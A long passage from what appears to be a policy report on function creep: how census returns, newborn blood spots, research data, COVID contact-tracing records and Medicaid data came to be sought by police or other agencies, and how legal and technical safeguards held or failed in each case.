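American agencies kept asking for census returns after 1947, mostly about businesses. When the Federal Munitions Board wanted confidential returns from manufacturers, officials narrowed the request by agreeing that the Census Bureau would release them only if the firms waived confidentiality. In 1953 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained that the bureau would give it only what it gave the public, so access was prevented. Government lawyers then sought the copies that companies kept of their own census forms. The Supreme Court sided with them in 1961, in a case about the St. Regis Paper Company, but Congress restored the protection in 1962, so this case counts as reversed after the fact.

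The census laws became Title 13 of the US Code in 1954. Title 13 limits individual answers to statistical uses and lets only sworn staff see them. An employee who discloses them faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. In 1976 Congress also removed most of the remaining language that allowed the release of individual answers, according to *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022). The penalties might deter a director who, like Capt, was willing to act before the law allowed it. They would not have protected the 79 people in Washington, because Congress had authorised that disclosure.

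The protection still did not cover tables. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security special tabulations of Arab Americans from the 2000 census, including counts by ZIP code and detailed ancestry. A bureau official told Scientific American that the information was already public. The department said it needed the figures to decide which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation that Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". The explanation is certainly weak, because the same census asked what language people spoke at home, which would have been more useful than ancestry for choosing the signs.

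The tabulations became public knowledge in 2004 and caused an outcry. These accounts contain no evidence that the department used them to find or question anyone, so the case is comparable to 1942 only in the kind of data involved. But Title 13 again failed to prevent the handover of small-area data on an ethnic group, for the same reason the 1929 law had failed.

Congress lifted statistical confidentiality again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the Patriot Act gave investigators a way to obtain individual records from federal education surveys. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*, a list of documents compiled by Anderson and Seltzer, lists both this provision and the 1942 law as wartime changes to established practice.

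### The proposal for 2030

On 10 September 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau published a proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). It would exclude unauthorised immigrants and others without a green card from the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states. It would also drop questions about race and ethnicity from the census form. The bureau asked for comments on adding a question about legal status and proposed using tax and other administrative records to check or fill in answers, according to MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation.

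The government argues that the Constitution requires a count of people by "usual residence", that residence involves an element of allegiance, and that the count should be colour-blind. It also says the changes would protect the core census data and make the census more efficient. The efficiency argument has some merit, because using records that other agencies already hold can spare a household a question or a visit from a census taker.

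The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, replies that the Constitution requires counting the whole number of persons in each state, and that every census since 1790 has counted people where they live regardless of citizenship. CREW (2026), a government watchdog, argues that asking about legal status would make the count less accurate. CREW also asked for any data-sharing agreements between the bureau and Homeland Security, but the department said it could not identify any. The bureau received nearly 150,000 comments, including some from six former directors, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026).

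The two changes to the form have opposite effects on the risk of function creep. The 1942 tables came from the census question on race, and Seltzer and Anderson consider not collecting such data the ultimate safeguard. The Dutch took much the same approach to data on religion. But the ACLU points out that enforcing the Voting Rights Act and other civil rights laws depends on data about race.

Legal status would be a similarly dangerous new category. The American Community Survey already asks a sample of households about citizenship each year, but a sample cannot give reliable figures for a single block, as a question to every household could. Title 13 would still bar the bureau from giving immigration officers anyone's answers, but it would not clearly stop them from using tables that showed where people without legal status lived. A 2026 ban on adding statistical noise to census figures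 has also removed one way of blurring such tables.

When the government planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, focus group participants told researchers they thought the aim was to find undocumented immigrants (KERA News, 2018). The Census Bureau has not adopted a citizenship question for 2030, so no agency can have asked for the answers yet, and Title 13's protection of them has not been tested.

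## Case reports: research collections and newborn blood samples sought by police

Many countries test newborn babies for rare diseases by pricking the heel and drying a few drops of blood on a card. The card preserves the child's DNA for decades, so researchers like to keep it and police sometimes want it. No archive of these police requests has been found that is comparable to the chief clerk's files at the Commerce Department. The evidence consists of individual cases that became public through a famous trial, a lawsuit or a journalist's request for records, so it cannot show how often safeguards fail.

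### Sweden and Norway

Sweden has kept blood samples from newborns since 1975 in the PKU biobank, named after the metabolic disease phenylketonuria. In September 2003 a man stabbed the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, who died the next day. The police asked the biobank for a suspect's newborn sample to compare with DNA from the crime scene. *If you build it, they will come* (O'Doherty, Christofides and colleagues, 2016) reports that the biobank agreed without a court order and that the comparison led to a conviction.

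Swedish law limits the use of PKU samples to a list of medical and research purposes, which does not include solving crimes. But the police have a general power to seize evidence, and lawyers argued afterwards about which rule should prevail. The Lindh case did not settle the question, because the biobank never made the police go to court. The list rates as "failed" on the five-step scale because the biobank did not rely on it.

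Opening the biobank to the police was still under consideration, and IBTimes UK later reported that private firms, including insurers, might also get access. Sweden's prosecution authority, Åklagarmyndigheten, wanted narrower access. Its *Yttrande över betänkandet Framtidens biobanker* (2018), a comment on a government inquiry, argues that investigators of especially serious crimes should be able to seize tissue from biobanks other than the PKU biobank, under extensive legal safeguards.

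The police have since gained other sources. *Legislation for forensic investigative genetic genealogy in Sweden* describes a law that lets them search DNA genealogy databases, which people use to find relatives. A prosecutor must approve the search, and the case must be a murder or aggravated rape that less invasive methods could not solve. The Swedish Government's bill introducing this law also proposed comparing suspects' faces and fingerprints with the migration agency's records. Protecting one collection may have shifted some of the demand to others, including one that holds data on immigrants.

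In Norway the police did have to go to court. They suspected a cancer patient of an armed robbery, but the patient had died six months after it, and the tissue samples were in a hospital biobank. The Norwegian Supreme Court refused to let the police compare the samples with DNA from the robbery. In another case the court let a man test a dead patient's tissue to find out who his parents were, because it found that his right to know outweighed the rule requiring the donor's consent.

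Some new uses had wide support. After the 2004 Asian tsunami, Sweden temporarily changed its law so that newborn samples could help identify the dead. O'Doherty and colleagues note that the change had critics, but parliament made it openly and for one disaster, and bereaved families benefited.

### New Jersey's blood spots

New Jersey requires a blood test within 48 hours of birth and screens more than 110,000 babies a year. The state used to keep the leftover blood for 23 years, and many parents did not know. In one criminal investigation, the police had DNA from a crime scene but not enough evidence against the man they suspected. They obtained his son's newborn blood spot from the state laboratory and compared it with the crime scene DNA. The son was by then about nine years old, according to Law360's *NJ Suit Shines Light On Police Use Of Infant Blood In Probes*.

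The police used a subpoena to get the child's blood spot, then a warrant to take a cheek swab from the father, according to the public defender's complaint quoted in Techdirt's *New Jersey Sued Again For Giving Cops Access To Newborn Babies’ DNA*. The order matters because a judge must approve a warrant, while prosecutors can issue a grand jury subpoena themselves. The state had collected the blood to protect the child's health, and the police used it to get evidence against the child's father.

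In 2022 the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender and New Jersey Monitor, a news site, sued for copies of the subpoenas. The health department had refused even to disclose how many it had received. The records eventually showed that four law-enforcement agencies had issued five grand jury subpoenas over about five years (Knapp, 2024, *N.J. Attorney General’s new directive limits use of baby blood samples*).

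Counts like this are rare in the literature on function creep. This one suggests that police seldom used the blood spots, but it covers only one state and one period. *Certificates of confidentiality* (Wolf, Ram and colleagues, 2024) reports that American police had used newborn screening DNA in "at least five" criminal cases. New Jersey alone accounts for that many, so the national figure may mostly reflect where somebody sued for the records.

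A 2009 lawsuit revealed a larger transfer in Texas, where the state had given 800 newborn samples to a military laboratory to help build a national DNA database for missing persons and unsolved cases. Texas later destroyed 5.3 million stored samples, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), a law firm that has represented parents in these disputes. This case counts as reversed after the fact.

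New Jersey changed its rules in June 2024, while a group of parents was suing over the storage of newborn blood samples. The health department cut the retention period to two years for babies who test negative and ten years for those who test positive, though parents can choose a different period. The department began destroying old samples that November, and by mid-2025 it had destroyed more than 60 per cent of those it had identified as past the new limits, according to Biometric Update.

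On the same day as the retention change, New Jersey's attorney general restricted police access in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive No. 2024-03* (2024). A police force must now ask the director of the state's Division of Criminal Justice for approval in writing and explain what makes the case exceptional, as WRNJ Radio's *AG Platkin issues directive to law enforcement regarding use of blood samples* reported. It must also use the legal process the directive specifies. The state's Department of Health promises not to release a child's information to police without a parent's consent unless the directive allows it.

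The directive covers state and local police but not federal agencies, and a later attorney general could withdraw it without a vote in the legislature. No request under the new rules is on record, so they count as untested. The old arrangements failed because nothing in them stopped the police from using the blood spots.

The parents have not persuaded a court that the storage is unconstitutional. Judge Georgette Castner dismissed their first amended complaint in August 2025 and the next version on 30 October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *New Jersey defends blood-sample retention; parents demand consent* (2026). She held that the parents lacked standing (the right to bring a claim) over how the state might use or share the blood. A state official had testified in writing that the laboratory had used these children's samples only for screening. The parents plan to appeal, according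 to *Court Dismisses New Jersey Parents’ Lawsuit Challenging Retention of Baby Blood* (2026), by their lawyers at the Institute for Justice. In Michigan, parents won a similar case in 2023, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in June 2025, according to Law360's *NJ Parents Keep Fighting State Over Storage Of Babies' DNA*.

The standing rule makes it hard for parents to challenge function creep, because a court may find the risk too speculative to consider before the police use a sample, and the family may never find out afterwards. Lawsuits have done more by putting pressure on states than by winning judgments. The Minnesota case ended in a settlement and the destruction of 1.1 million samples, and New Jersey shortened its retention period voluntarily.

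### The Certificate of Confidentiality

American law protects research data much more strongly than it protects newborn blood spots. Congress created the Certificate of Confidentiality in 1970 for studies of drug use, after researchers testified that they would risk jail rather than name their participants. In 1988 it extended Certificates to any research that collects sensitive information about identifiable people. Researchers still had to apply for them, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was issuing about 1,000 new Certificates a year, according to *Institutional Review Boards’ Use and Understanding of Certificates of Confidentiality*.

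The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made Certificates mandatory for federally funded research of this kind, and NIH now includes them in the terms of its grants. Other researchers can apply for one. The Certificate goes to the university or hospital, so the institution's lawyers decide how to respond to a demand, even if the scientist who made the promise to participants disagrees.

If a detective sends a university a subpoena or warrant for a participant's interview notes or blood sample, the university must refuse unless the participant consents or one of the law's exceptions applies. The same goes for demands from civil litigants, legislators and government agencies. If a copy gets out anyway, nobody can use it as evidence without the participant's consent. The protection covers every copy and never expires.

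Before 2016 the law protected names and other identifying details, but researchers could disclose them voluntarily. The new law covers all identifiable, sensitive information and no longer permits voluntary disclosure, though it also has wider exceptions. Unlike Title 13, it sets no specific penalty for a breach, but a university that broke the rule could face sanctions under its grant.

The best-known test was *People v. Newman* in 1973. Police looking for a homicide suspect wanted photographs of the patients at a methadone clinic in New York. A court held the clinic's director, Dr Newman, in contempt for refusing to hand them over, but New York's highest court ruled that the Certificate protected the photographs. This is a clear case of prevention, because the police did not get the photographs despite having a serious reason to request them. However, Wolf and colleagues find little legal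 reasoning in the decision for later courts to use.

*State v. Bradley*, a North Carolina case from 2006, raised more doubts. The defendant wanted a prosecution witness's research records to challenge the witness's testimony. The trial court refused because it thought the records were irrelevant to the defence, but it let lawyers for both sides see them while they prepared the appeal. The appeal court later withdrew the defendant's access. By then the lawyers had read the records, so the protection counts as reversed after the fact. Neither court considered whether the Certificate would have barred disclosure if the records had been relevant.

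The case did not settle whether a defendant's constitutional right to present a defence can override a Certificate. Wolf and colleagues think it could in exceptional cases, but they say a judge should first read the records privately and release only what the defence needs. They also note that a ruling for a defendant would not entitle the police to the same records. This distinction is sound because a defendant needs evidence to avoid prison, while the police usually have other ways to investigate.

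Universities' lawyers have often avoided testing the law. In interviews, they said that explaining the Certificate often persuaded the other side to give up. If it did not, they offered redacted data or suggested other sources, such as medical records, which HIPAA allows police to obtain more easily. In court they often preferred other arguments, because losing a Certificate case could weaken the protection for everyone. Certificates have probably stopped more requests than the published cases suggest, but some of those requesters may have found the same facts in medical records.

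The 2016 wording gives the lawyers a better argument because it makes research data "immune from the legal process", almost the same phrase that Congress added to the census law after the St. Regis Paper case. The Supreme Court later held that the revised census law created a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence, and refused two local governments access to census data. Wolf and colleagues argue that Certificates should get the same treatment. Their argument is convincing for ordinary subpoenas, but O'Doherty and colleagues doubted that Certificates would withstand a demand based on national security, and *Newman* does not settle that question.

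A strong privilege also blocks some worthwhile requests. In Kentucky, a non-profit group asked for data from a study of racial fairness in sentencing. The state's attorney general decided that the Certificate barred the release of the data, because someone could have identified people by combining them with public records.

### Promises without a privilege

Boston College had no such privilege for the interviews it recorded between 2000 and 2006 with about 50 former paramilitaries about the conflict in Northern Ireland. The interviewers promised to keep the tapes confidential until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the tapes on behalf of British authorities investigating the 1972 murder of Jean McConville. American courts enforced the subpoenas, but an appeals court reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11.

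The promise of confidentiality did not protect the interviews. The appeal court narrowed the request because most of the interviews had little to do with the murder, and it would have done so without the promise. The investigators had a good reason to ask, since McConville's children had waited decades for an explanation. But the interviewees had taken a legal risk, relying on a promise that the college could not keep. In 2014 the college offered to return the recordings to those who were still alive.

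UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers, made them a more careful promise. It said it would not give the police access unless a court forced it to. No police request to UK Biobank is publicly known, so the policy counts as untested.

Its rules for researchers have held up less well. UK Biobank (2026) reported three cases in which people exported records that contained no names from its secure platform, and the data then appeared in a listing on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. These cases involved unauthorised access and breach of contract, not function creep, and they reveal little about how UK Biobank would respond to a police request. But they show that copies can leave its control, and its promise to make the police go to court protects only the copies it still holds.

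### Short retention or legal privilege

Once a sample is destroyed, no later request can obtain it, even one backed by a new law, a compliant official or a federal subpoena. By contrast, Congress could suspend the Certificate law, as it suspended the ban on disclosing census data in 1942. Destruction also doesn't depend on a lawyer raising the right argument or a judge understanding it.

Deletion protects a sample only once its retention period ends. With more than 110,000 births a year, New Jersey's two-year rule leaves the state with over 220,000 recent samples at any time. The rule would have removed the nine-year-old's blood spot if the child had tested negative, but if the child had tested positive for a disorder, the ten-year limit would have applied and the police could still have found the sample. Destroying a card also doesn't remove a DNA profile already made from it, a limit that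 deletion shares with other technical measures.

Keeping samples for only a short time can harm medicine and families. Sweden could use its newborn samples after the tsunami only because it had kept them for years. A study that follows people into old age could not continue if it had to destroy its samples after two years, so it needs a legal privilege. Certificates suit this kind of research because they let scientists keep and share data while barring the use of that data in court.

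A Certificate would not normally cover the blood spots in a state screening laboratory, because it applies to material that someone created or compiled for research. A state could combine the two safeguards by destroying each spot soon after screening unless the parents agreed to donate it to research. A Certificate could then protect the donated spots. This arrangement might also ease a dispute that has stalled the long-term renewal of the federal screening law, according to Clinical Laboratory News' *Newborn screening faces a privacy crossroads* (2026).

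## Contact-tracing data and the police: a comparison across countries

The newborn blood cases became public one at a time, over decades and under very different laws. The COVID-19 pandemic allows a closer comparison, because in 2020 many governments built contact-tracing systems within months of each other and chose different safeguards. Contact tracing means finding people who have been near someone infected so that they can get tested or isolate. The systems therefore recorded who had met whom, or who had been where, which is also information that police want when they investigate a murder.

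### TraceTogether in Singapore

TraceTogether ran on a phone app or a small token. Nearby devices exchanged Bluetooth signals, and each kept an encrypted record of its encounters for 25 days, without recording locations. If a user tested positive, the government sent them a PIN to upload the record. A companion system, SafeEntry, logged visits to shops and offices on a government server.

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data would "purely" serve contact tracing, according to We, The Citizens, a Singapore newsletter. The police had already requested some of it in May, while investigating a murder that took place that month, according to Siew (2021), in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good*. They used their general access power under section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code. Desmond Tan, the junior home affairs minister, later told Parliament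 that they got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app (Tan, 2021, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

Balakrishnan found out in late October, when a member of the public asked whether he was sure that the police would not use the data in murder cases. Mothership (2021) reported that his staff checked and told him that the Code applied and that the police had used it once. The cabinet then discussed whether to exempt the data. Meanwhile, the government was telling residents that restrictions would ease only if at least 70 per cent of them joined TraceTogether, a level they reportedly reached on 21 December.

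The public learned of the police power on 4 January 2021, when Tan answered a question from a member of parliament (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The next day Balakrishnan told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC [Criminal Procedure Code]" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021).

Opposition leader Singh reported in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021) that some Singaporeans suspected officials of holding back the news until enough people had joined. There is no proof of that motive, and Balakrishnan said he had always intended to correct the record. But the government kept recruiting users for about two months after he knew his assurance was wrong. The assurance failed on the five-step scale, and the police learned nothing only because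 the suspect didn't have the app.

Parliament passed a law on 2 February, one day after the government introduced it. Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) bars the police from demanding identifiable contact-tracing data, under the Code or any other law, unless they are investigating a serious offence. It lists seven categories:

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
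- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault.

Only Parliament can add a category to the list. People may refuse an order that falls outside it, and officials who misuse the data face up to two years in prison. But the police do not need a judge's approval. Tan said an officer of at least inspector rank would have to make each request and the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it, but the bill contains neither condition.

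The ministers argued against exempting the data completely. Balakrishnan said it would be "unconscionable" to hold the police back when someone's life or safety was at stake, and gave the example of officers finding a kidnapped child's token (Malay Mail (2021)). Tan suggested that after a terrorist attack the data could identify the other plotters before they struck again. Balakrishnan also noted that the police can demand bank and phone records under the same Code, so a full exemption would have given Bluetooth contact data more protection than bank records.

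Singh replied that the police already had cameras, phone forensics and witnesses, and that their convenience might not justify damaging trust in the middle of a pandemic. His colleague Sylvia Lim doubted that the data would help much, since people switch off Bluetooth and leave tokens at home. She also asked who would decide whether a case fell within the categories, and how defendants could use the data to clear themselves if it was deleted after 25 days (Lim 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). Tan answered that the courts would decide whether an offence qualified. Singh and Lim's Workers' Party would have preferred no police access but backed the bill because it considerably narrowed section 20. The smaller Progress Singapore Party opposed it, and some members wanted to add more crimes.

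The kidnapping example is a strong argument for emergency access but a weaker one for the whole list, which includes possessing a weapon and capital drug offences, where a life seldom depends on getting the contacts within hours. The only actual request came before the new law and produced nothing useful. No request under the new law is on record, so the seven-category limit counts as untested.

According to the digital ministry's notice, MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted all the data by February 2024 except those from the May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely. The ministry says the data may be needed if someone challenges the conviction or sentence years later. That is reasonable, but Balakrishnan had told Parliament that data used in investigations would be deleted once court proceedings ended. It is also odd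 that the police had any data to keep, since the request had yielded "no useful data". Siew says the request was for the victim's data, which might explain this. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit of the deletion.

### Two Australian apps

Lim had cited Australia as a country that kept contact-tracing data from the police. Its federal app, COVIDSafe, launched on 27 April 2020 and also recorded Bluetooth encounters, which users who tested positive could upload to a national data store. Less than three weeks later, the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the app's data for anything but contact tracing and a few supporting tasks, such as keeping the system secure. The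 Act overrode inconsistent laws, so the police could not use a general access power to obtain the data. It also made it a crime to decrypt the records on a phone, or for an employer or shop to require people to use the app.

The Act made an exception for police who incidentally collected COVIDSafe data while lawfully copying a suspect's phone. They committed no offence if they deleted the data as soon as practicable and didn't use them.

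The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security found no evidence that any of six intelligence agencies had deliberately accessed the data, according to the privacy regulator's final report, *Report under Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act 1988* (OAIC, 2022). The regulator also checked that the health department had deleted the national store. This is better evidence than most systems have, but the inspector's review did not cover police forces. The store also held little that would interest police. Only three state and territory health authorities had ever used it when the regulator examined their access. No police request is on record, so the ban was never tested.

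The federal ban did not cover the check-in apps that the states built. In Western Australia, people used SafeWA to scan a code when they entered a café or shop. When the app launched in November 2020, the state premier, Mark McGowan, promised on Facebook that only the health department's contact tracers would be able to see the data, as Australian Times reports. But the app's privacy policy, which users had to accept, said the department might disclose their information to law enforcement.

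Police first demanded SafeWA data from Western Australia's health department on 14 December 2020, within weeks of the app's launch. By the end of May 2021 they had obtained six orders from justices of the peace and made one request without an order, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*. The investigations included a murder, a stabbing, a possible breach of quarantine and an assault that left someone with a cut lip. The department supplied data three of the seven times. It disclosed the police access in March 2021 only because the state's Auditor General, who was examining the app, asked about it.

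In 6PR's *'I make no apology'*, Western Australia's police commissioner, Chris Dawson, defended police access to check-in records, which had helped them investigate the murder of a biker gang leader. The access was legal until June 2021, when the Parliament of Western Australia's *Protection of Information* (2021) restricted the records to contact tracing. The Act overrides the police's power to obtain orders for the records and makes the records inadmissible in almost all court cases. However, it let police keep using records they had already obtained under an order.

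The three disclosures count as failures and the other four demands as cases where disclosure was prevented, though it is unclear what prevented it. The department did not comply with a February order but did comply with one in March, under the same law. The officials handling the orders or the details of each case may explain the difference. The last few demands may still have been open when the ban came in.

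Canberra's local government proposed banning police use of data from its check-in app before any scandal had occurred. An August 2021 document (ACT Parliamentary Counsel, 2021) stated that nobody had tried to obtain the data for police purposes, but that the human rights commissioner wanted to stop courts from compelling its disclosure.

### Luca and the Mainz police

In Germany, police in Mainz got around both a legal ban and a technical safeguard. Luca, a private check-in app for restaurants and events, encrypted guest records so that nobody could read them unless both the venue and the local health office agreed to unlock them. The federal Infection Protection Act allowed such records to be used only for contact tracing.

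In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a Mainz restaurant. Investigators asked the health office for the guest list, and the office obtained the details of 21 people from the operator of a contact-tracing app and passed them on. Police then contacted those people as possible witnesses. The health office had reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to get the data (Murphy, 2022, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*).

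The authorities admitted that this was unlawful. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings and said that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or disregarded it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). Prosecutors promised not to use the data further, so the case counts as reversed after the fact.

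Luca's developers said they often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). If so, the safeguards prevented many disclosures, although the company had an obvious interest in saying so. The encryption protected records from police who went to the company directly, but it could not protect them from a health office that was entitled to unlock them and willing to misstate why it wanted them.

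### Red codes in Zhengzhou

In China, local officials misused a contact-tracing system to restrict people's movements. Each province and city had a health code app that showed green for people free to travel and red for those who were infected or had been close to someone infected. People with a red code could not board trains or enter many buildings.

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped paying out savings. When depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, their health codes turned red, some as they scanned in at the main railway station (Chang and Luo, 2022, *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*). The city's discipline watchdog later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes (Chen, *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*). Only 446 of them had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The others were outside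 Henan and had scanned images of the city's codes shared online. Somebody had presumably matched a list of bank customers to the health code system, since the scans alone could not reveal who had money in the banks.

The rules already prohibited this use of red codes. Henan had regulations on managing health codes, and a national health official repeated that the codes were for epidemic control only (Zhang 2022, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*). But the two people who ordered the red codes were senior members of the city's pandemic command, so no independent custodian controlled their access to the system. The watchdog removed one from his post, demoted the other and disciplined three people who had carried out the order.

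That also counts as reversed after the fact, but the reversal may not have lasted. About two weeks later, nine depositors in different provinces told Sixth Tone that their codes had turned red again (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). The city blamed a system upgrade. Some depositors were planning another protest that day, and their codes turned green within minutes of a call to the city's hotline, which makes a random fault harder to believe.

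### Keeping the records on phones

The exposure notification software that Apple and Google released in May 2020 left no list of contacts for anyone to demand.

1. Each phone creates a new random key every day and uses it to generate short codes, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth and changes every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Nearby phones store the codes they receive for about two weeks.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload their own recent daily keys to a health authority's server.
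4. Every other phone downloads those keys, regenerates the codes and checks for matches in its own memory. If it finds a long enough encounter, it alerts its owner.

With exposure notification, the server holds random keys from infected people, but no names and no record of who met whom. TraceTogether also kept encounters on the phone at first, but Singapore's government could decrypt them and link them to registered users, so a police order for one phone could expose the owner's contacts. The codes on a phone seized under exposure notification do not identify anyone by themselves, but investigators who held two phones and could extract the keys from one might still show that their owners had met.

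The design that kept encounter data from the police also kept it from contact tracers, who could not use it to phone people at risk or work out where an outbreak had started. Germany's official app used this Apple and Google design, but many venues also used Luca, an app that gave health offices a guest list. Police in Mainz used Luca data to find witnesses.

### Israel: from security to health

In Israel, the domestic security service, the Shin Bet, gave data to the health ministry rather than the reverse. In March 2020 the government authorised the Shin Bet to use phone records it held for counter-terrorism to find people who had been near COVID-19 patients. The ministry then ordered those people to isolate.

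Israel's government began using phone records to trace coronavirus contacts under emergency regulations, without a vote in parliament. Most people would consider stopping an epidemic a more benign purpose than surveillance, and the records covered people who would never have installed an app. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the programme could not continue without legislation, and parliament passed a law in July. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking mainly to patients who would not cooperate with contact tracers. This limit does not count as a safeguard that held, because it came after about a year of use.

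Western Australia did something similar on a smaller scale. Its health department used public transport card records, security camera footage and border passes held by the police for contact tracing. The Auditor General criticised the department for telling the public too little about this.

### What limits the comparison

The two Australian apps collected different data, so comparing them does not show whether an early ban keeps the police away. A check-in log gives a detective a list of possible witnesses at a known place and time, whereas Bluetooth records show only which devices were close together. The data that police obtained in Western Australia and Mainz came from check-in logs. Police might not have requested COVIDSafe's Bluetooth records even without a ban.

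Police powers also differed. Officers in Singapore could issue an order for the data themselves, while those in Western Australia usually went to a justice of the peace. Police have fewer reasons to request contact-tracing data where there is little violent crime, and there is less data to request where few people use the app. Western Australia's disclosures became public through an audit and Singapore's through a question in Parliament, so a country where police obtained the data but nobody asked about it could look the same as one where they never obtained it.

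Western Australia before and after its June 2021 ban on police access is the fairest comparison, because the police force and the type of data stayed the same. But there is no published count of requests after the ban that is comparable to the auditor's count from before it. The Mainz case is firmer evidence that a clear ban can fail when the body holding the data cooperates with the police.

| System | Held centrally | Law on other uses | Access sought | Result |
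|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether to February 2021 | Encounters uploaded by infected users | General access power | Once | Failed, though the police got no useful data |
| TraceTogether from February 2021 | Same | Police access for seven categories of serious offence | None on record | Never tested |
| COVIDSafe | User details and uploaded encounters | Ban with criminal penalties | None on record | Never tested |
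| SafeWA to June 2021 | Check-ins | Police could obtain orders | Seven times | Three failed, four prevented |
| SafeWA from June 2021 | Same | Ban with criminal penalties | None on record | Never tested |
| Luca | Encrypted check-ins | Ban | Often, according to the developers | Mainz reversed after the fact; developers report refusing other requests |
| Zhengzhou health code | Health status and scans | Epidemic control only | Officials in the pandemic command used it themselves | Reversed after the fact; red codes reappeared |
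| Exposure notification | Random keys of infected users | Varied by country | None on record | Never tested |
| Shin Bet phone tracking | Phone records | Emergency regulations, then a statute | By the government, for public health | Partly reversed after the fact |

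## Court records: Medicaid data and US immigration enforcement

*California v. HHS*, a lawsuit over American health records, is better documented than the contact-tracing cases because officials had to explain their data sharing to a judge while it was still going on. The filings show how one safeguard, a court order, fared from the first injunction through three admitted breaches.

### The promise and the transfers

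Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The states run it, supervised by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and must send CMS records about the people they cover. The Minnesota Department of Human Services tells patients that the state does not give their details to immigration officers directly, but that CMS may. People in the country unlawfully generally cannot get full Medicaid coverage, but the programme pays for their emergency care and some states insure them with state money, so the records include many of their addresses.

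Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people. Since at least 2013, it had publicly followed a policy of not using Medicaid data for enforcement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) said on its website that it used patients' information only to run its health programmes. Official websites also promised that the government "won't use any immigration status you share with us" for enforcement. Five senators quoted this promise in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026).

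In June 2025 CMS began sending patient data to DHS. On 10 June, four days after Medicaid officials objected in an internal legal memo, senior HHS officials ordered the transfer "by 5:30 ET today", according to emails that the Associated Press obtained and Fortune (2025) reported. On 9 July the agencies signed a data-sharing agreement giving ICE direct access to CMS databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Twenty states led by California had sued on 1 July, and Kentucky and Wisconsin joined later.

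Using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement counts as function creep because officials had told patients that their data would not be used that way. The government still had a serious argument, since enforcing immigration law is a legitimate aim and noncitizens usually have to report their addresses to DHS anyway. A current address also makes agents less likely to go to the wrong home.

### An injunction that demanded reasons

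On 12 August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of Medicaid data with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) because of the way the agencies had reversed their policy. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, forbids arbitrary changes and requires a fuller explanation if people have relied on the old policy. But in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Chhabria wrote that nothing seemed "categorically unlawful" about DHS getting data from other agencies.

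Chhabria found no sign that the agencies had weighed the disruption to Medicaid, or considered giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally. The states had submitted evidence that immigrants were leaving the programme out of fear. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* cites a survey from that year in which 51 per cent of immigrant adults worried that health officials or providers might pass on their information. The injunction barred HHS from sharing the suing states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and barred DHS from using the data it already had.

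The order would expire 14 days after both agencies completed a reasoned decision-making process. In a footnote, Chhabria doubted that CMS could have kept its old policy if DHS had objected. The promise to patients therefore had the same weakness as the Singapore minister's assurance about TraceTogether.

The agencies took about three months to produce their reasons. On 21 November the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) notified the court that they had finished and that the injunction would expire on 9 December. ICE had decided to give "little to no weight" to the fact that people in the country unlawfully had relied on the old promise, and that its need for current addresses mattered more. CMS adopted the same analysis in a public notice and committed to sharing only the minimum required. The states went back to court, and the first injunction stayed in force until 5 January 2026.

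### Why the judge let part of the sharing go ahead

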